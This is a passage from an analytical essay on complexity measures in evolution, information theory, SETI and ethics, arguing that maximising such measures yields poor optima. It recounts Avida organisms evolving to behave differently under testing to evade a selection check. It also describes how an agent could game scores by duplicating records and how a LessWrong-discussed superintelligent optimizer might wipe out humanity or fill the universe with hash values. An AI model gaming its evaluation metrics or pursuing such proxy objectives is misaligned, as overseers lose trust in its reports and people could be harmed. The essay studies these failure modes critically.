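An artificial environment could bring a genome close to its maximum physical complexity. Suppose each organism gets a small reproductive advantage for every letter of its genome that matches a random key of a million letters. If copying errors are rare enough, selection will fix the right letter at almost every site, giving the genome a physical complexity of nearly a million letters, or two million bits. By comparison, Adami and colleagues put the complexity of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes respiratory illness, at somewhat less than a million letters.

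The population would almost certainly never find the complete key if partial matches earned no advantage, just as EQU never evolved when it alone earned a reward. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit on how much information selection can accumulate per generation. They also found that each bit requires the least variation in fitness when selection on individual sites is weak, as it is when many partial matches each earn a small reward.

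A random key has no short description, but a random number generator can produce one quickly. A key of a million A's would give the same score, and one sentence could then specify both the environment and the genome. The designer could also write the sequence into the first organism instead of waiting for it to evolve. This optimum therefore has a short description and takes little computation to reach.

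A genome at the limit also has no free sites for storing new information. Adami and colleagues note that free sites are extremely important for further evolution and that a longer genome provides "blank tape" for recording more about the environment. If genome length stayed constant, a population at the limit could adapt to something new only by giving up information it already had.

### Populations of clones

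The practical estimate can be gamed even without a special environment. If someone fills a population with a thousand copies of one random 100-letter sequence, every organism has the same letter at each site. The estimate is therefore the maximum, 100, although the sequence may do nothing.

The same error occurs naturally. When a beneficial mutation spreads, the rest of the genome it arose in spreads too, so free sites look fixed until new mutations vary them again. Adami and colleagues saw the estimate overshoot after each of these events and at the start of the experiment, when every organism was a copy of the ancestor. A type can also take over by chance alone, as *Quasilocalization under coupled mutation-selection dynamics* (2026) points out. Mirmomeni and colleagues warn that shared descent creates a "spurious signature of information".

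Small populations make the error worse. Huang found that the estimate from living populations exceeded a more accurate one by 21.4 instructions with 900 organisms, 10.0 with 3,600 and 1.6 with 14,400.

Huang's more accurate method replaces each instruction in one genome with every alternative, measures how fast each mutant copies itself in isolation, and calculates how common each would become in an infinite population. It doesn't use the variation in the actual population. With 26 types of instruction and 100 sites, this takes 2,500 tests, which are easy to run in Avida but nearly impossible with natural organisms.

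Biologists who study natural sequences can give close relatives less weight instead. *Improved contact prediction in proteins* (2012) describes a standard method that weights each sequence by $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of near-duplicates in the sample, counting the sequence itself. *3D RNA and functional interactions from evolutionary couplings* (2015) treats most RNA sequences as near-duplicates if they differ at fewer than 20 percent of sites, and adds up the weights to get the effective number of sequences.

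A thousand clones have an effective number of one. The weights don't restore the missing variation, so every site still looks fixed, but the low effective number shows that the sample is far too small. Someone could deliberately get around this check by randomizing 40 of the 100 sites in each copy and keeping the other 60 the same. Almost all pairs would then differ at more than 20 sites, so the thousand sequences would have an effective number above 900, and 60 meaningless sites would look conserved.

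Ordinary samples have a milder version of this problem. In simulations of sequences evolving along a family tree, *Impact of phylogeny on structural contact inference from protein sequence data* (2022) found that the time at which pairs of sites first mutated accounted for about half the variation in how conserved they appeared.

### Organisms that behaved differently when tested

Testing mutants in isolation prevents the error with clones, but it works only if organisms behave the same way in the test as in the population. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes an Avida experiment in which they behaved differently.

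Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without letting them evolve faster replication. As *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts, the system paused at every mutation, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise.

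The test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. They passed the test because they appeared not to replicate, then replicated quickly in the main population. Ofria changed the test to use random inputs like those in the normal environment. Some organisms then evolved to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test and could still benefit from the tasks later. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main population and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

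Ofria's experiment shows that a population can evolve a way around a criterion that nobody expected to fail, and then around the repair. It doesn't show that a population would get around a complexity test, because Ofria was selecting against fast replication, not for complexity. A programmer could defeat Huang's method more directly by writing an organism that adds up its own instructions before copying and stops if the total has changed. Most single mutations would then be fatal, even in stretches of nonsense code, so the method would count the nonsense as information.

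### The choice of environment

Adami and Cerf could defend the million-letter key as real information. In their view, no sequence has meaning by itself, and a genome that matches the key does correspond to something in its world. Adami and colleagues similarly argue that lines on paper become information only when someone discovers that they correspond to actual streets. By this reasoning, the matching genome holds information about the key just as a bacterium's genes hold information about the chemistry of its host.

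This is a good answer to the objection that the measure counts noise as information, but it makes a genome's score depend on its environment. *Mycoplasma mycoides* has a complexity of nearly a million letters in the nasal passages and close to zero almost everywhere else, because it can't survive there. In one of Huang's experiments, the first genome to perform EQU lost 9.9 instructions' worth of information when the test environment stopped rewarding EQU, though none of its instructions had changed. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) defines a related measure by the fraction of possible configurations that perform a function to a given degree. This measure is also undefined until someone chooses the function.

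In Avida, the experimenters choose which operations to reward. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports the common view that Avida populations quickly exhaust a fairly simple environment, and notes that Adami's group responded by rewarding more operations. The genomes became more complex because this gave them more to encode.

Someone who set out to maximize physical complexity would have the same freedom, and could raise the score most easily by choosing an environment that requires a longer key. The measure counts information about a rainforest and information about a million coin tosses equally, so anyone who preferred the genome adapted to the rainforest would need a reason from outside the measure to value that information more.

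## Why optimally encoded information looks like noise

Informative letters in a single genome look just like the others. Efficiently encoded messages are similarly hard to recognize, because good encoding removes the patterns an outsider could find. As a result, many measures that give noise a score of zero also give zero to the best-encoded information.

### A text before and after compression

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) proves the basic theorem. If a source has an entropy of $H$ bits per symbol and a channel carries $C$ bits per second, some code can send symbols at any rate below $C/H$ per second, but no code can exceed $C/H$. A code can therefore compress a long text from the source to about $H$ bits per symbol, but no further.

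Shannon gives the example of a source that picks the letters A, B, C and D independently, with unequal probabilities. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. A plain code uses two bits for every letter, while Shannon's code gives common letters shorter codes:

| Letter | Probability | Plain code | Shannon's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 00 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 01 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 10 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 11 | 111 |

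In the text ABAACABDAABAADCB, the letters have exactly these frequencies. The two codes turn it into:

- *Plain:* 00010000100001110000010000111001 (32 bits, of which 10 are ones)
- *Compressed:* 0100011001011100100011111010 (28 bits, of which 14 are ones)

The plain version has more than twice as many zeros as ones, which an outsider would soon notice in a longer text. In the compressed version, the first bit of each letter's code shows whether the letter is A, which has probability 1/2. If it isn't, the next bit shows whether it is B, again with probability 1/2, and a third bit distinguishes C from D, which are equally likely. Every bit therefore behaves like a fair coin toss, whatever came before it. No statistical test can tell the compressed stream from coin tosses, but anyone with the table can recover every letter.

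The same reasoning applies to other sources. If a compressed file had a substantial regularity, such as more zeros than ones, a second code could use it to shorten the file further, so the first code would not be optimal. Shannon estimated that English is about 50 percent redundant, counting only patterns that extend over about eight letters. *Using Information Theory Approach to Randomness Testing* proposes using compression programs to test for randomness, since a sequence that can be compressed has some regularity. An efficiently compressed archive would pass such a test.

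The resemblance to noise isn't always perfect, as Hayashi explains in *Second order asymptotics in fixed-length source coding and intrinsic randomness*. Suppose a file of fixed length has to store a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, with a 1 percent chance of failure. By Hayashi's formulas, the file needs about 471,200 bits, but the tosses can supply only about 466,800 bits that are within 1 percent of perfect randomness. Some possible files must therefore occur less often than others. The gap is under 1 percent of the file's length, and an observer without the codebook wouldn't know which files to look for.

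### The most informative radiation

In *The physical limits of communication*, Lachmann, Newman and Moore extend the result to electromagnetic radiation, such as radio and light. They ask how much information a sender can transmit this way with a fixed energy budget.

1. *Store the message in a tube.* The sender has a long tube with perfectly reflecting walls and can create any possible state of the electromagnetic field inside it. Each state stands for a different message, and the sender hands the whole tube to the receiver.
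2. *Maximize the information.* The average information per message is the Shannon entropy of the states. States with more energy use up more of the budget, so the sender should choose them less often. For a fixed average energy, the entropy is highest when a state of energy $E$ has a probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, where the budget determines $T$.
3. *Compare the result with heat.* Physicists maximize the same formula to describe radiation in thermal equilibrium, where $T$ is the temperature in units of energy. The best set of messages therefore has the same statistics as thermal radiation.
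4. *Open the tube.* The sender removes one end, and the radiation travels to the receiver with all its information. No other set of messages from the same volume with the same average energy can carry more. If one did, running it backwards would trap it in the tube and produce an entropy above the maximum.

The intensity of the signal at photon energy $\varepsilon$ is then

$$I(\varepsilon) \propto \frac{\varepsilon^3}{e^{\varepsilon/T}-1}$$

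This is the spectrum of a black body, an ideal thermal radiator that most stars and planets roughly resemble. An outside receiver could not find the message by looking for patterns in particular frequency bands, because any pattern would mean the encoding was not optimal.

Lachmann and colleagues calculate that one watt can carry at most $1.61 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second between a transmitter and receiver of one square metre each, a metre apart. Their formula gives a signal at this limit an apparent temperature of 86 kelvin, or −187 °C. At about 166 watts, the optimal signal would have the same spectrum as a black body at human body temperature, 37 °C.

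The argument assumes a noiseless channel, a sender with perfect control of the field and a receiver that can measure the energy, timing, polarization and direction of every photon. Lachmann and colleagues call it "only a thought experiment" and don't show how to reach the limit. The fixed energy budget is more realistic, at least over long distances. In *End-to-end interstellar communication system design for power efficiency*, Messerschmitt (2013) argues that interstellar senders should save power rather than bandwidth because they need so much power.

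Most receivers can't measure the exact direction of each photon, and a broadcaster may not know where the receivers are. In that case, the best spectrum is proportional to $\varepsilon/(e^{\varepsilon/T}-1)$, which Lachmann and colleagues describe in an earlier version of the paper as easy to distinguish from an ordinary black body's. An outsider could therefore tell that the source wasn't an ordinary warm object. But the spectrum is also that of the thermal noise a warm resistor sends along a cable, and an outsider couldn't learn anything about the message from it.

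Background noise also changes the best signal. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) cites Shannon's result that the sender should concentrate power at the quietest frequencies, so that signal and noise together reach a constant level there, which the receiver would pick up as a flat hiss. In *Physical Limits to Communication*, Lloyd, Giovannetti and Maccone (2004) found that the same limits apply to information encoded in matter as in light.

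### How redundancy raises the score

The compressed version of Shannon's text is equivalent to fair coin tosses, so its statistical complexity is zero. To predict the plain version, one must know whether the next bit is the first or second of a pair and, if it is the second, what the first was. This gives three causal states with probabilities 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8, so the plain version, although less efficiently coded, has a higher statistical complexity of 1.41 bits.

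Sending everything twice raises the score much more. Suppose a sender divides the compressed text into blocks of 1,000 bits and sends each block twice in a row. A perfect predictor must store its position in the 2,000-step cycle, which takes 11 bits, and the bits it has seen that are yet to be repeated, which average 500. The score is about 511 bits, although the text now takes twice as long to send.

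| Signal | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | Statistical complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 1 | 0 |
| Compressed text | 1 | 0 |
| Plain two-bit text | 0.875 | 1.41 |
| Beacon that repeats one pulse and 1,023 gaps | 0 | 10 |
| Compressed text with every 1,000-bit block sent twice | 0.5 | 511 |

An efficient archive therefore scores the same as coin tosses, and lower than a beacon that carries no new information after its first cycle. The transmissions of a civilization close to the physical limit would score about the same as the heat radiation from a warm body. An agent told to raise the score of its own records could simply duplicate them, and longer blocks would raise the score further, to about half a million for blocks of a million bits.

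Excess entropy, the LMC measure and neural complexity are also zero for independent fair bits. The shortest program for a deep object is shallow, so compressing an archive as far as possible would remove its logical depth. Compression changes sophistication little if the program that restores the text is short, but ordinary texts already have almost no sophistication. Physical complexity is an exception, because it can be at its maximum for a genome whose letters look random.

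### Error correction

One objection is that real messages need some redundancy because channels introduce errors. Shannon describes a code by Richard Hamming that adds three check bits to every four message bits. These are parity checks, like those that nearly maximized neural complexity, and together they locate any single error in the seven-bit block. A perfect predictor must track the position in the block and the unfinished checks, so the statistical complexity is 4.4 bits instead of zero.

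More efficient codes spread their checks over longer blocks. If a channel flips 1 percent of bits, then by Shannon's formula at most 919 of every 1,000 bits can carry the message. A 1,000-bit block at that limit would have 81 check bits, and with typical checks its statistical complexity would be about 84 bits.

Error correction therefore gives an efficient message a positive score, but the score depends on the quality of the channel. The same archive would need fewer checks on a better channel, so it would score lower. Sending blocks twice would still score much higher than the efficient code, so the incentive to waste capacity remains.

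An outsider would also find it hard to detect the checks. Shannon showed that the best signals for a channel with white noise must resemble white noise. Polyanskiy and Verdú (2013), in *Empirical distribution of good channel codes with non-vanishing error probability*, proved that many statistics of a signal received from a near-optimal code can be predicted without knowing the code. They also found one way that such signals differ sharply from noise. In the example with 1 percent errors, a valid block arrives without errors about once in 23,000 blocks, whereas coin tosses would produce a valid block only about once in $2 \times 10^{24}$. To detect this difference, an observer has to know which blocks are valid or collect enough data to work it out.

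### Decoders and keys

Another reply is to measure the archive together with its decoder and the people who use it. The archive's bits determine the decoded text, so the combined system would score high on a measure of dependence, such as neural complexity. This is the most complete reply, but it requires deciding what counts as a decoder. For any random file, there is an equally long key that turns it into *Hamlet*, so including that key in the system would make any noise count as an encoded play.

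Requiring the decoder to be much shorter than the archive rules out such keys. But a disk of coin tosses and its backup depend on each other just as strongly as an archive and its decoded text, so the measure would still reward an agent for making copies of noise. It is reasonable to prefer the archive because people read it, but that means valuing how information is used as well as how it is structured.

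Another objection is that encrypted data only looks random, because it has a shorter description that includes the key. Suppose someone encrypts a million bits of Shannon's plain text with a 256-bit key. An observer with limited computing time and no key would see noise, as with the output of a secure pseudorandom generator. An observer with unlimited time could try every key and would find a description consisting of about 875,000 bits, the key and a short program.

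But the 125,000 bits saved come from redundancy in the plain text. If the sender compresses the text before encrypting it, the result is 875,000 bits long and almost certainly has no substantially shorter description, with or without the key. A measure with unlimited computing time can therefore detect encrypted text only if the sender left redundancy in it. Because it needs unlimited time, nobody could calculate the score in practice.

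### Looking for signals from other civilizations

The same problem arises in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Garrett (2026), in *Beyond the Beacon*, calls entropy an ambiguous indicator because compressed or encrypted data can have very high entropy and be practically indistinguishable from noise. An uncompressed message should have detectable structure and intermediate entropy, but instruments and interstellar space can also create structure, so finding it doesn't prove that a signal contains a message.

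Decoding can depend heavily on redundancy. In a simulation described in *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), Zenil and others treated the Arecibo message, a simple picture that astronomers broadcast in 1974, as an unknown string of bits. They tried arranging the bits in different ways, and a local dip in estimated algorithmic complexity revealed the correct two-dimensional layout. The method works because the picture contains regularities that appear only when its rows line up. If the astronomers had compressed the picture optimally, there would have been no such dip.

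Senders who want strangers to notice them therefore have a reason to encode their signals inefficiently. In 1869, Charles Cros proposed that signals to Mars or Venus should follow simple periodic laws. Prime numbers were suggested more recently, but *The Search for Technosignatures* points out that they have low Kolmogorov complexity, so they may make a good beacon without being evidence of a complex message. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) explains that the most common proposals concentrate a signal in a very narrow range of frequencies or times, because natural sources spread their radiation more widely.

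Such beacons carry almost no information. *A new class of SETI beacons that contain information* (2012) proposes a compromise, in which the sender transmits a broadband message together with a delayed copy of it. A receiver can detect the repetition without knowing the code by comparing the recording with itself at different delays. For the same transmitter power, the signal stands out less from the background than a narrow-band beacon, but it can carry a long message. The duplication that raised the score in the table is useful here because the receiver doesn't already share a code with the sender. If they shared a codebook and had a reliable channel, the duplication would only waste capacity, but the score would be just as high.

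## The case for complexity as a goal, and whether poor optima defeat it

Vidal and Delahaye make the fullest proposal for treating complexity as a goal. They argue that complexity is valuable for its own sake, although they measure it by logical depth rather than statistical complexity. Unless complexity has such value, a sender who shares a reliable code with the receiver has no reason to send a text twice just to raise its statistical complexity. The main objection to their proposal is that the highest-scoring objects are not worth having.

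### The ethics of organized complexity

Vidal and Delahaye want an ethics that any agent could adopt, including a robot or an extraterrestrial, and that could assign a value to any object. They think most ethical systems put human happiness above everything else. With such a system, we can't explain why a symphony has value in itself or decide whether it would be wrong to destroy a distant planet full of life.

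Their argument starts from things people already try to protect, such as living beings, books, works of art and scientific theories. All of these took a long time to develop and would be hard to rebuild. Energy is a poor measure of this history. Making an aluminium ingot takes a lot of energy, but the ingot isn't complex, and no energy flows through a painting. Vidal and Delahaye therefore choose logical depth, at least as a first approximation, and call what it measures "organized complexity". They propose three imperatives:

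- *Preserve it.* People should protect species, monuments and data. Destroying one of a hundred copies of a book is less serious than destroying the last one.
- *Augment it.* Creating new complexity is as important as conserving the old.
- *Recursively promote it.* People should support whatever preserves and augments complexity. A mathematician can prove a theorem, publish it in a book, found a library to keep the book, or help a government that pays for libraries. A library's security system has little depth itself, but is valuable for what it protects.

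Many accepted values follow from these imperatives. Killing a person destroys a unique and very deep object, and a member of an endangered species deserves more care than a member of a common one.

Other consequences are less welcome. Applied strictly, the theory would make a genius more valuable than an average person. Vidal and Delahaye instead treat all human lives as equal, because doing otherwise would create serious social and political difficulties. They also say we should prefer totalitarian societies if they proved better at preserving and creating complexity, though they think democracies are better at both.

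One suggestion is that the rise of organized complexity could replace happiness as the utility function to be maximized in a utilitarian framework.

### Five ways of adding up depth

Anyone who wants to maximize depth has to decide how to add it up across people, countries or galaxies. Vidal and Delahaye list five possibilities and don't choose between them:

| Conception | What to maximize |
|---|---|
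| Global | The depth of everything taken together |
| Additive | The sum of the components' depths |
| Egalitarian | The depth of the shallowest component |
| Elitist | The depth of the deepest component |
| Nashian | The product of the components' depths |

The global and additive conceptions differ mainly in how they treat copies. A program that prints a book can print it twice with a few extra instructions, so two identical books together are hardly deeper than one. A second copy therefore adds almost nothing under the global conception but counts in full under the additive one. Vidal and Delahaye point out that anyone who wants to maximize happiness has to make a similar choice.

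The choice affects ordinary decisions, such as whether to send a copy of a rare book to a library that lacks it. But all five conceptions can have the same optimum. Suppose an agent has a thousand blank disks and enough computing power for $10^{18}$ steps. By the slow growth law, nothing it makes from a short program can have a depth much greater than the number of steps it runs, so neither a single disk nor the whole collection can have a depth much above $10^{18}$.

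The agent can spend nearly all its steps on one long hash chain, print a million of the values, and copy them onto every disk. Copying takes very few steps by comparison. If the hash function has no shortcut, each disk has a depth of about $10^{18}$, and so does the collection. The sum of the disks' depths is about $10^{21}$, and the minimum, the maximum and the product are also as high as they can be. A thousand identical disks of hash values are therefore practically the best result under every conception on the list.

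### Two related proposals

In *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, Zenil (2018) is sympathetic to using computation in ethics but objects to making greater depth an end in itself. Bitcoin mining, for example, increases the world's depth and uses electricity without any evident benefit. Depth also gives little guidance for everyday choices. It doesn't settle whether to give to charity or torture an animal, and killing a neighbour might raise or lower depth.

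Zenil adds that defenders can answer almost any counterexample by saying that nobody can foresee what will increase depth in the long run, which makes the theory resemble religious dogma. If machines became better than people at producing depth, people would no longer matter under the theory. Zenil would keep the growth of depth only as a general direction and make immediate decisions by rules that people can apply, such as minimizing unnecessary suffering.

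Solis (2022), in *Complex-Information Ethics Theory*, an article in the *Journal of Big History*, proposes that people should perpetuate and enhance "net positive" things and processes that are deep in information. A system counts as complex if it has certain characteristics, such as many interacting parts without central control, self-organization and collective behaviour that its parts don't explain. Solis uses these characteristics rather than logical depth, partly because there is usually no practical way to find an object's shortest program. By this standard a forest is complex and a symphony isn't, though Solis considers the symphony valuable because it means something to people.

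Solis argues that complex systems have intrinsic value because without them there would be no moral agents and no ethics. This shows only that they are valuable as a means. The sun is just as necessary for moral agents, and Solis leaves it out because nobody can affect it. The "net positive" condition is more useful because it excludes smallpox and malaria, which cause misery that outweighs the value of their complexity.

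### The argument from optima

The objection to maximizing complexity has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On each measure, the highest-scoring object is cheap, repetitive, random-looking or unrecognizable.
2. A strong optimizer would produce that object, or find a way to fool the estimate.
3. The result would lack whatever made complexity seem valuable.
4. The measure is therefore not the goal that its proponents want.

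A discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*, shows how such an argument proceeds. The proposer wanted an objective that an extremely powerful optimizer could pursue without wiping out humanity. If $u$ describes the universe at some future time and $h$ describes humanity when the optimizer starts, the objective is to maximize

$$g(u) = D(u) - D(u/h)$$

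Here $D(u)$ is the depth of $u$, and $D(u/h)$ is its depth for a computer that already has $h$. The proposer expected a future that continued human history to score high, because it would be deep but much easier to compute from $h$. If the optimizer erased humanity and built something unrelated, $h$ would not help compute the result, and the score would be close to zero.

A commenter replied that the optimizer would repeatedly apply a hash function to $h$ and tile the universe with the result. The proposer objected that tiling would limit the universe's depth. Another participant answered that the optimizer would just keep hashing rather than literally tile.

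Someone else suggested that the optimizer could put people in stasis and superheat the moon. The proposer answered that heat isn't depth, but conceded that freezing humanity and making "fractal grey goo" would do better. But the proposer's rough estimates give the same score for both cases, about $D(h)$. A complete record of $h$ in a vault would also score about $D(h)$, because it is as deep as $h$ and a computer that has $h$ can copy it immediately. By these estimates, the optimizer could score just as well without keeping anyone alive.

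### Whether every optimum is poor

The measures' optima have different defects. A long cycle or a noisy copier maximizes statistical complexity, depending on what is limited, and a fixed picture alternating with static maximizes the López-Ruiz measure. Coins and parity checks come close to maximizing neural complexity, and a genome that copies a random key can maximize physical complexity. All of these are easy to specify or to make. A string with the highest sophistication is hard to specify and to make, but nobody could recognize it. Hash values have short descriptions but take a lot of work to compute.

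No comparable optimum is known for epiplexity, although deleting data can raise the score. Even if every existing measure has a poor optimum, someone might invent a better measure. The first premise therefore generalizes from the measures tried so far, and nobody has proved it for all possible measures.

Repetition is a weaker objection to depth than it seems, because under the global conception an agent gains almost nothing by filling a second planet with copies of the first. It would do better to use that planet for a longer computation. An agent would have a positive reason to make copies only under the additive, egalitarian or Nashian conceptions.

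Some optima are also valuable, because worthless and valuable objects can tie for the highest score. A repeated passage from *Hamlet* has the same statistical complexity as a repeated block of a 1 followed by zeros. This doesn't help a proponent much, because an agent that cared only about the score would be indifferent between the two and would make whichever took slightly less effort. Arbitrary symbols are usually easier to produce than a good play.

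### Whether an optimizer would find it

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually summarized as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. All four can affect complexity measures:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
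|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also selects for errors in the scores | The genome with the highest estimated physical complexity is probably one that the estimate overrates |
| Extremal | A relationship seen among ordinary objects fails for extreme ones | Deeper books may tend to be richer, but longer hash chains are not |
| Causal | Someone changes the score without changing what it was meant to indicate | A researcher fills a population with clones |
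| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | A museum pays for images by their unpacking time, and sellers use slow file formats |

A target can still be useful under some of these variants of Goodhart's law. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the score is the true goal plus random noise. Options with high scores then tend to be worse than they look, but are still better than average.

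Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that the damage depends on how often large errors occur. They write the score as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the error. If the two are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, and $G$ has a variance of $a$ and $\xi$ a smaller variance of $b$, then among options that score above a high threshold $m$, the expected value of the goal is about

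$$\frac{a}{a+b}\,m$$

If the goal has a variance of 4 and the difference between the score and the goal has a variance of 1, about 80 percent of a very high score reflects the goal. Raising the score threshold still improves the outcome, so Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

The result changes if the error is *heavy-tailed* (extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution) and the goal isn't. An extreme score is then almost always due to an extreme error. If the goal and the error are independent, selecting for higher scores eventually stops improving the goal. If large errors tend to occur where the goal is low, selection can drive the goal to its minimum.

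Using depth as a proxy for value resembles the worst case. An agent can keep adding depth by hashing for as long as it has computing power. Limited resources can make the problem worse, because hashing takes them away from useful work.

But limits can also prevent the worst outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that not every proxy becomes harmful and that the effects depend on the measure, the environment and the available choices. Simulated robots' bodies kept them from reaching the trivial optimum for predictive information. A museum that uses depth to decide which of a thousand old objects to keep can't choose a hash chain if none of them is one.

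An agent that wanted to maximize depth would also have a strong reason to preserve existing structures. Living things contain evidence of billions of years of evolution, and the slow growth law implies that nobody can replace that depth quickly.

However, under the global conception, an agent could preserve the depth of objects without preserving the objects. Logical depth applies to strings, and Vidal and Delahaye assume that a string can represent any object. A complete scan of a rainforest would be at least about as deep as the forest, since a short program could quickly extract the forest's description from it. The agent could therefore store the scan and clear the forest to make room for computers. Vidal and Delahaye could reply that a living forest continues to evolve and create new complexity, but this protects the forest only as long as it creates depth faster than the computers that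 would replace it. Zenil raised the same difficulty about people.

Their third imperative also makes it harder to rely on optimizers being weak. If people should promote whatever is best at increasing complexity, they have a reason to build stronger optimizers and remove the limits on them.

### Whether a proponent could accept the result

A proponent could agree that an optimizer would produce hash values but deny that this is bad. If long computation makes objects valuable, then the hash values are valuable. Vidal and Delahaye hold that deep inanimate objects have value and that an ethics for all agents shouldn't depend on human interests. They also accept that value can differ from taste. Someone may prefer to read an airport novel but would still save the last copy of a Nobel prize-winning novel over that of the airport novel.

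This position is consistent, but it undermines the main argument for Vidal and Delahaye's ethical theory, which is that the theory agrees with common judgments about people, endangered species and art. By the same standard, its disagreement with common judgments about hash values should count against it.

They don't seem willing to accept every consequence of depth anyway. When they explain why important scientific theories are valuable, they say that by effort they mean "a well-formed and well-informed effort". The definition of logical depth makes no such distinction, so this requirement has to come from somewhere else.

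A better defence is that people may be wrong to object to simple or repetitive outcomes. A participant in the LessWrong discussion mentioned the view that the best future would contain huge numbers of tiny happy beings, and gave the example of a universe filled with very happy kittens. Such a future would be highly repetitive and easy to specify in a short description, but it wouldn't be worthless, because the kittens would enjoy their lives.

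To show that an optimum is bad, a critic therefore has to identify something valuable that it lacks, beyond pointing out that it is easy to produce or repetitive. For the hash values, the critic can say that nobody enjoys them, learns from them or has any use for them. This reason relies on a view about what is valuable, and a proponent who thinks computation is valuable whether or not it benefits anyone can reject that view. The critic can use poor optima to show this proponent what the theory implies, but not to prove that the theory is false.

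### Why a good measure can be a bad goal

Most proponents would probably rather change the measure than accept the hash values. They could say that a bad optimum shows only that logical depth is an imperfect measure of complexity, and that complexity is still the right goal. Vidal and Delahaye allow for this when they say that other conceptions of complexity could support other versions of their ethics.

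This is a fair reply, but it leaves the goal undefined until someone finds a better measure. Solis avoids the problem by not using a measure, so there is no highest score to object to. But without a measure, the theory can't be used to work out how much forest a new city is worth, and Solis admits that weighing such benefits and harms can be daunting.

Feldman and Crutchfield defend complexity measures differently, by judging them on how they vary with a system's parameters instead of on which distributions maximize them. As an example, they calculated excess entropy for a chain of magnets at 10,000 random combinations of temperature, interaction strength and external magnetic field. Equally random chains can have different excess entropies, so the measure provides information about structure that the entropy rate doesn't. Excess entropy is useful here even though a noisy copier can score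 much higher, because the copier isn't one of the systems under study.

This is a good defence of a complexity measure, but it can't justify maximizing that measure. Physicists choose a system they want to understand and then calculate its score, whereas an agent that maximizes the score chooses the system because of its score. The agent has to compare everything it could build, including the noisy copier, and it can't ignore the optimum the way physicists do, because it is trying to reach it.

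Someone drawn to complexity as a value could adopt Feldman and Crutchfield's approach by giving up maximization. A conservationist could compare a forest's complexity before and after logging and investigate any sharp drop. Vidal and Delahaye also suggest using depth descriptively, to help explain why people value certain things. Neither use requires wanting the highest possible score. But the conservationist would still need some other reason to care about the forest, and some other way to judge whether a particular change in its complexity was good or bad.
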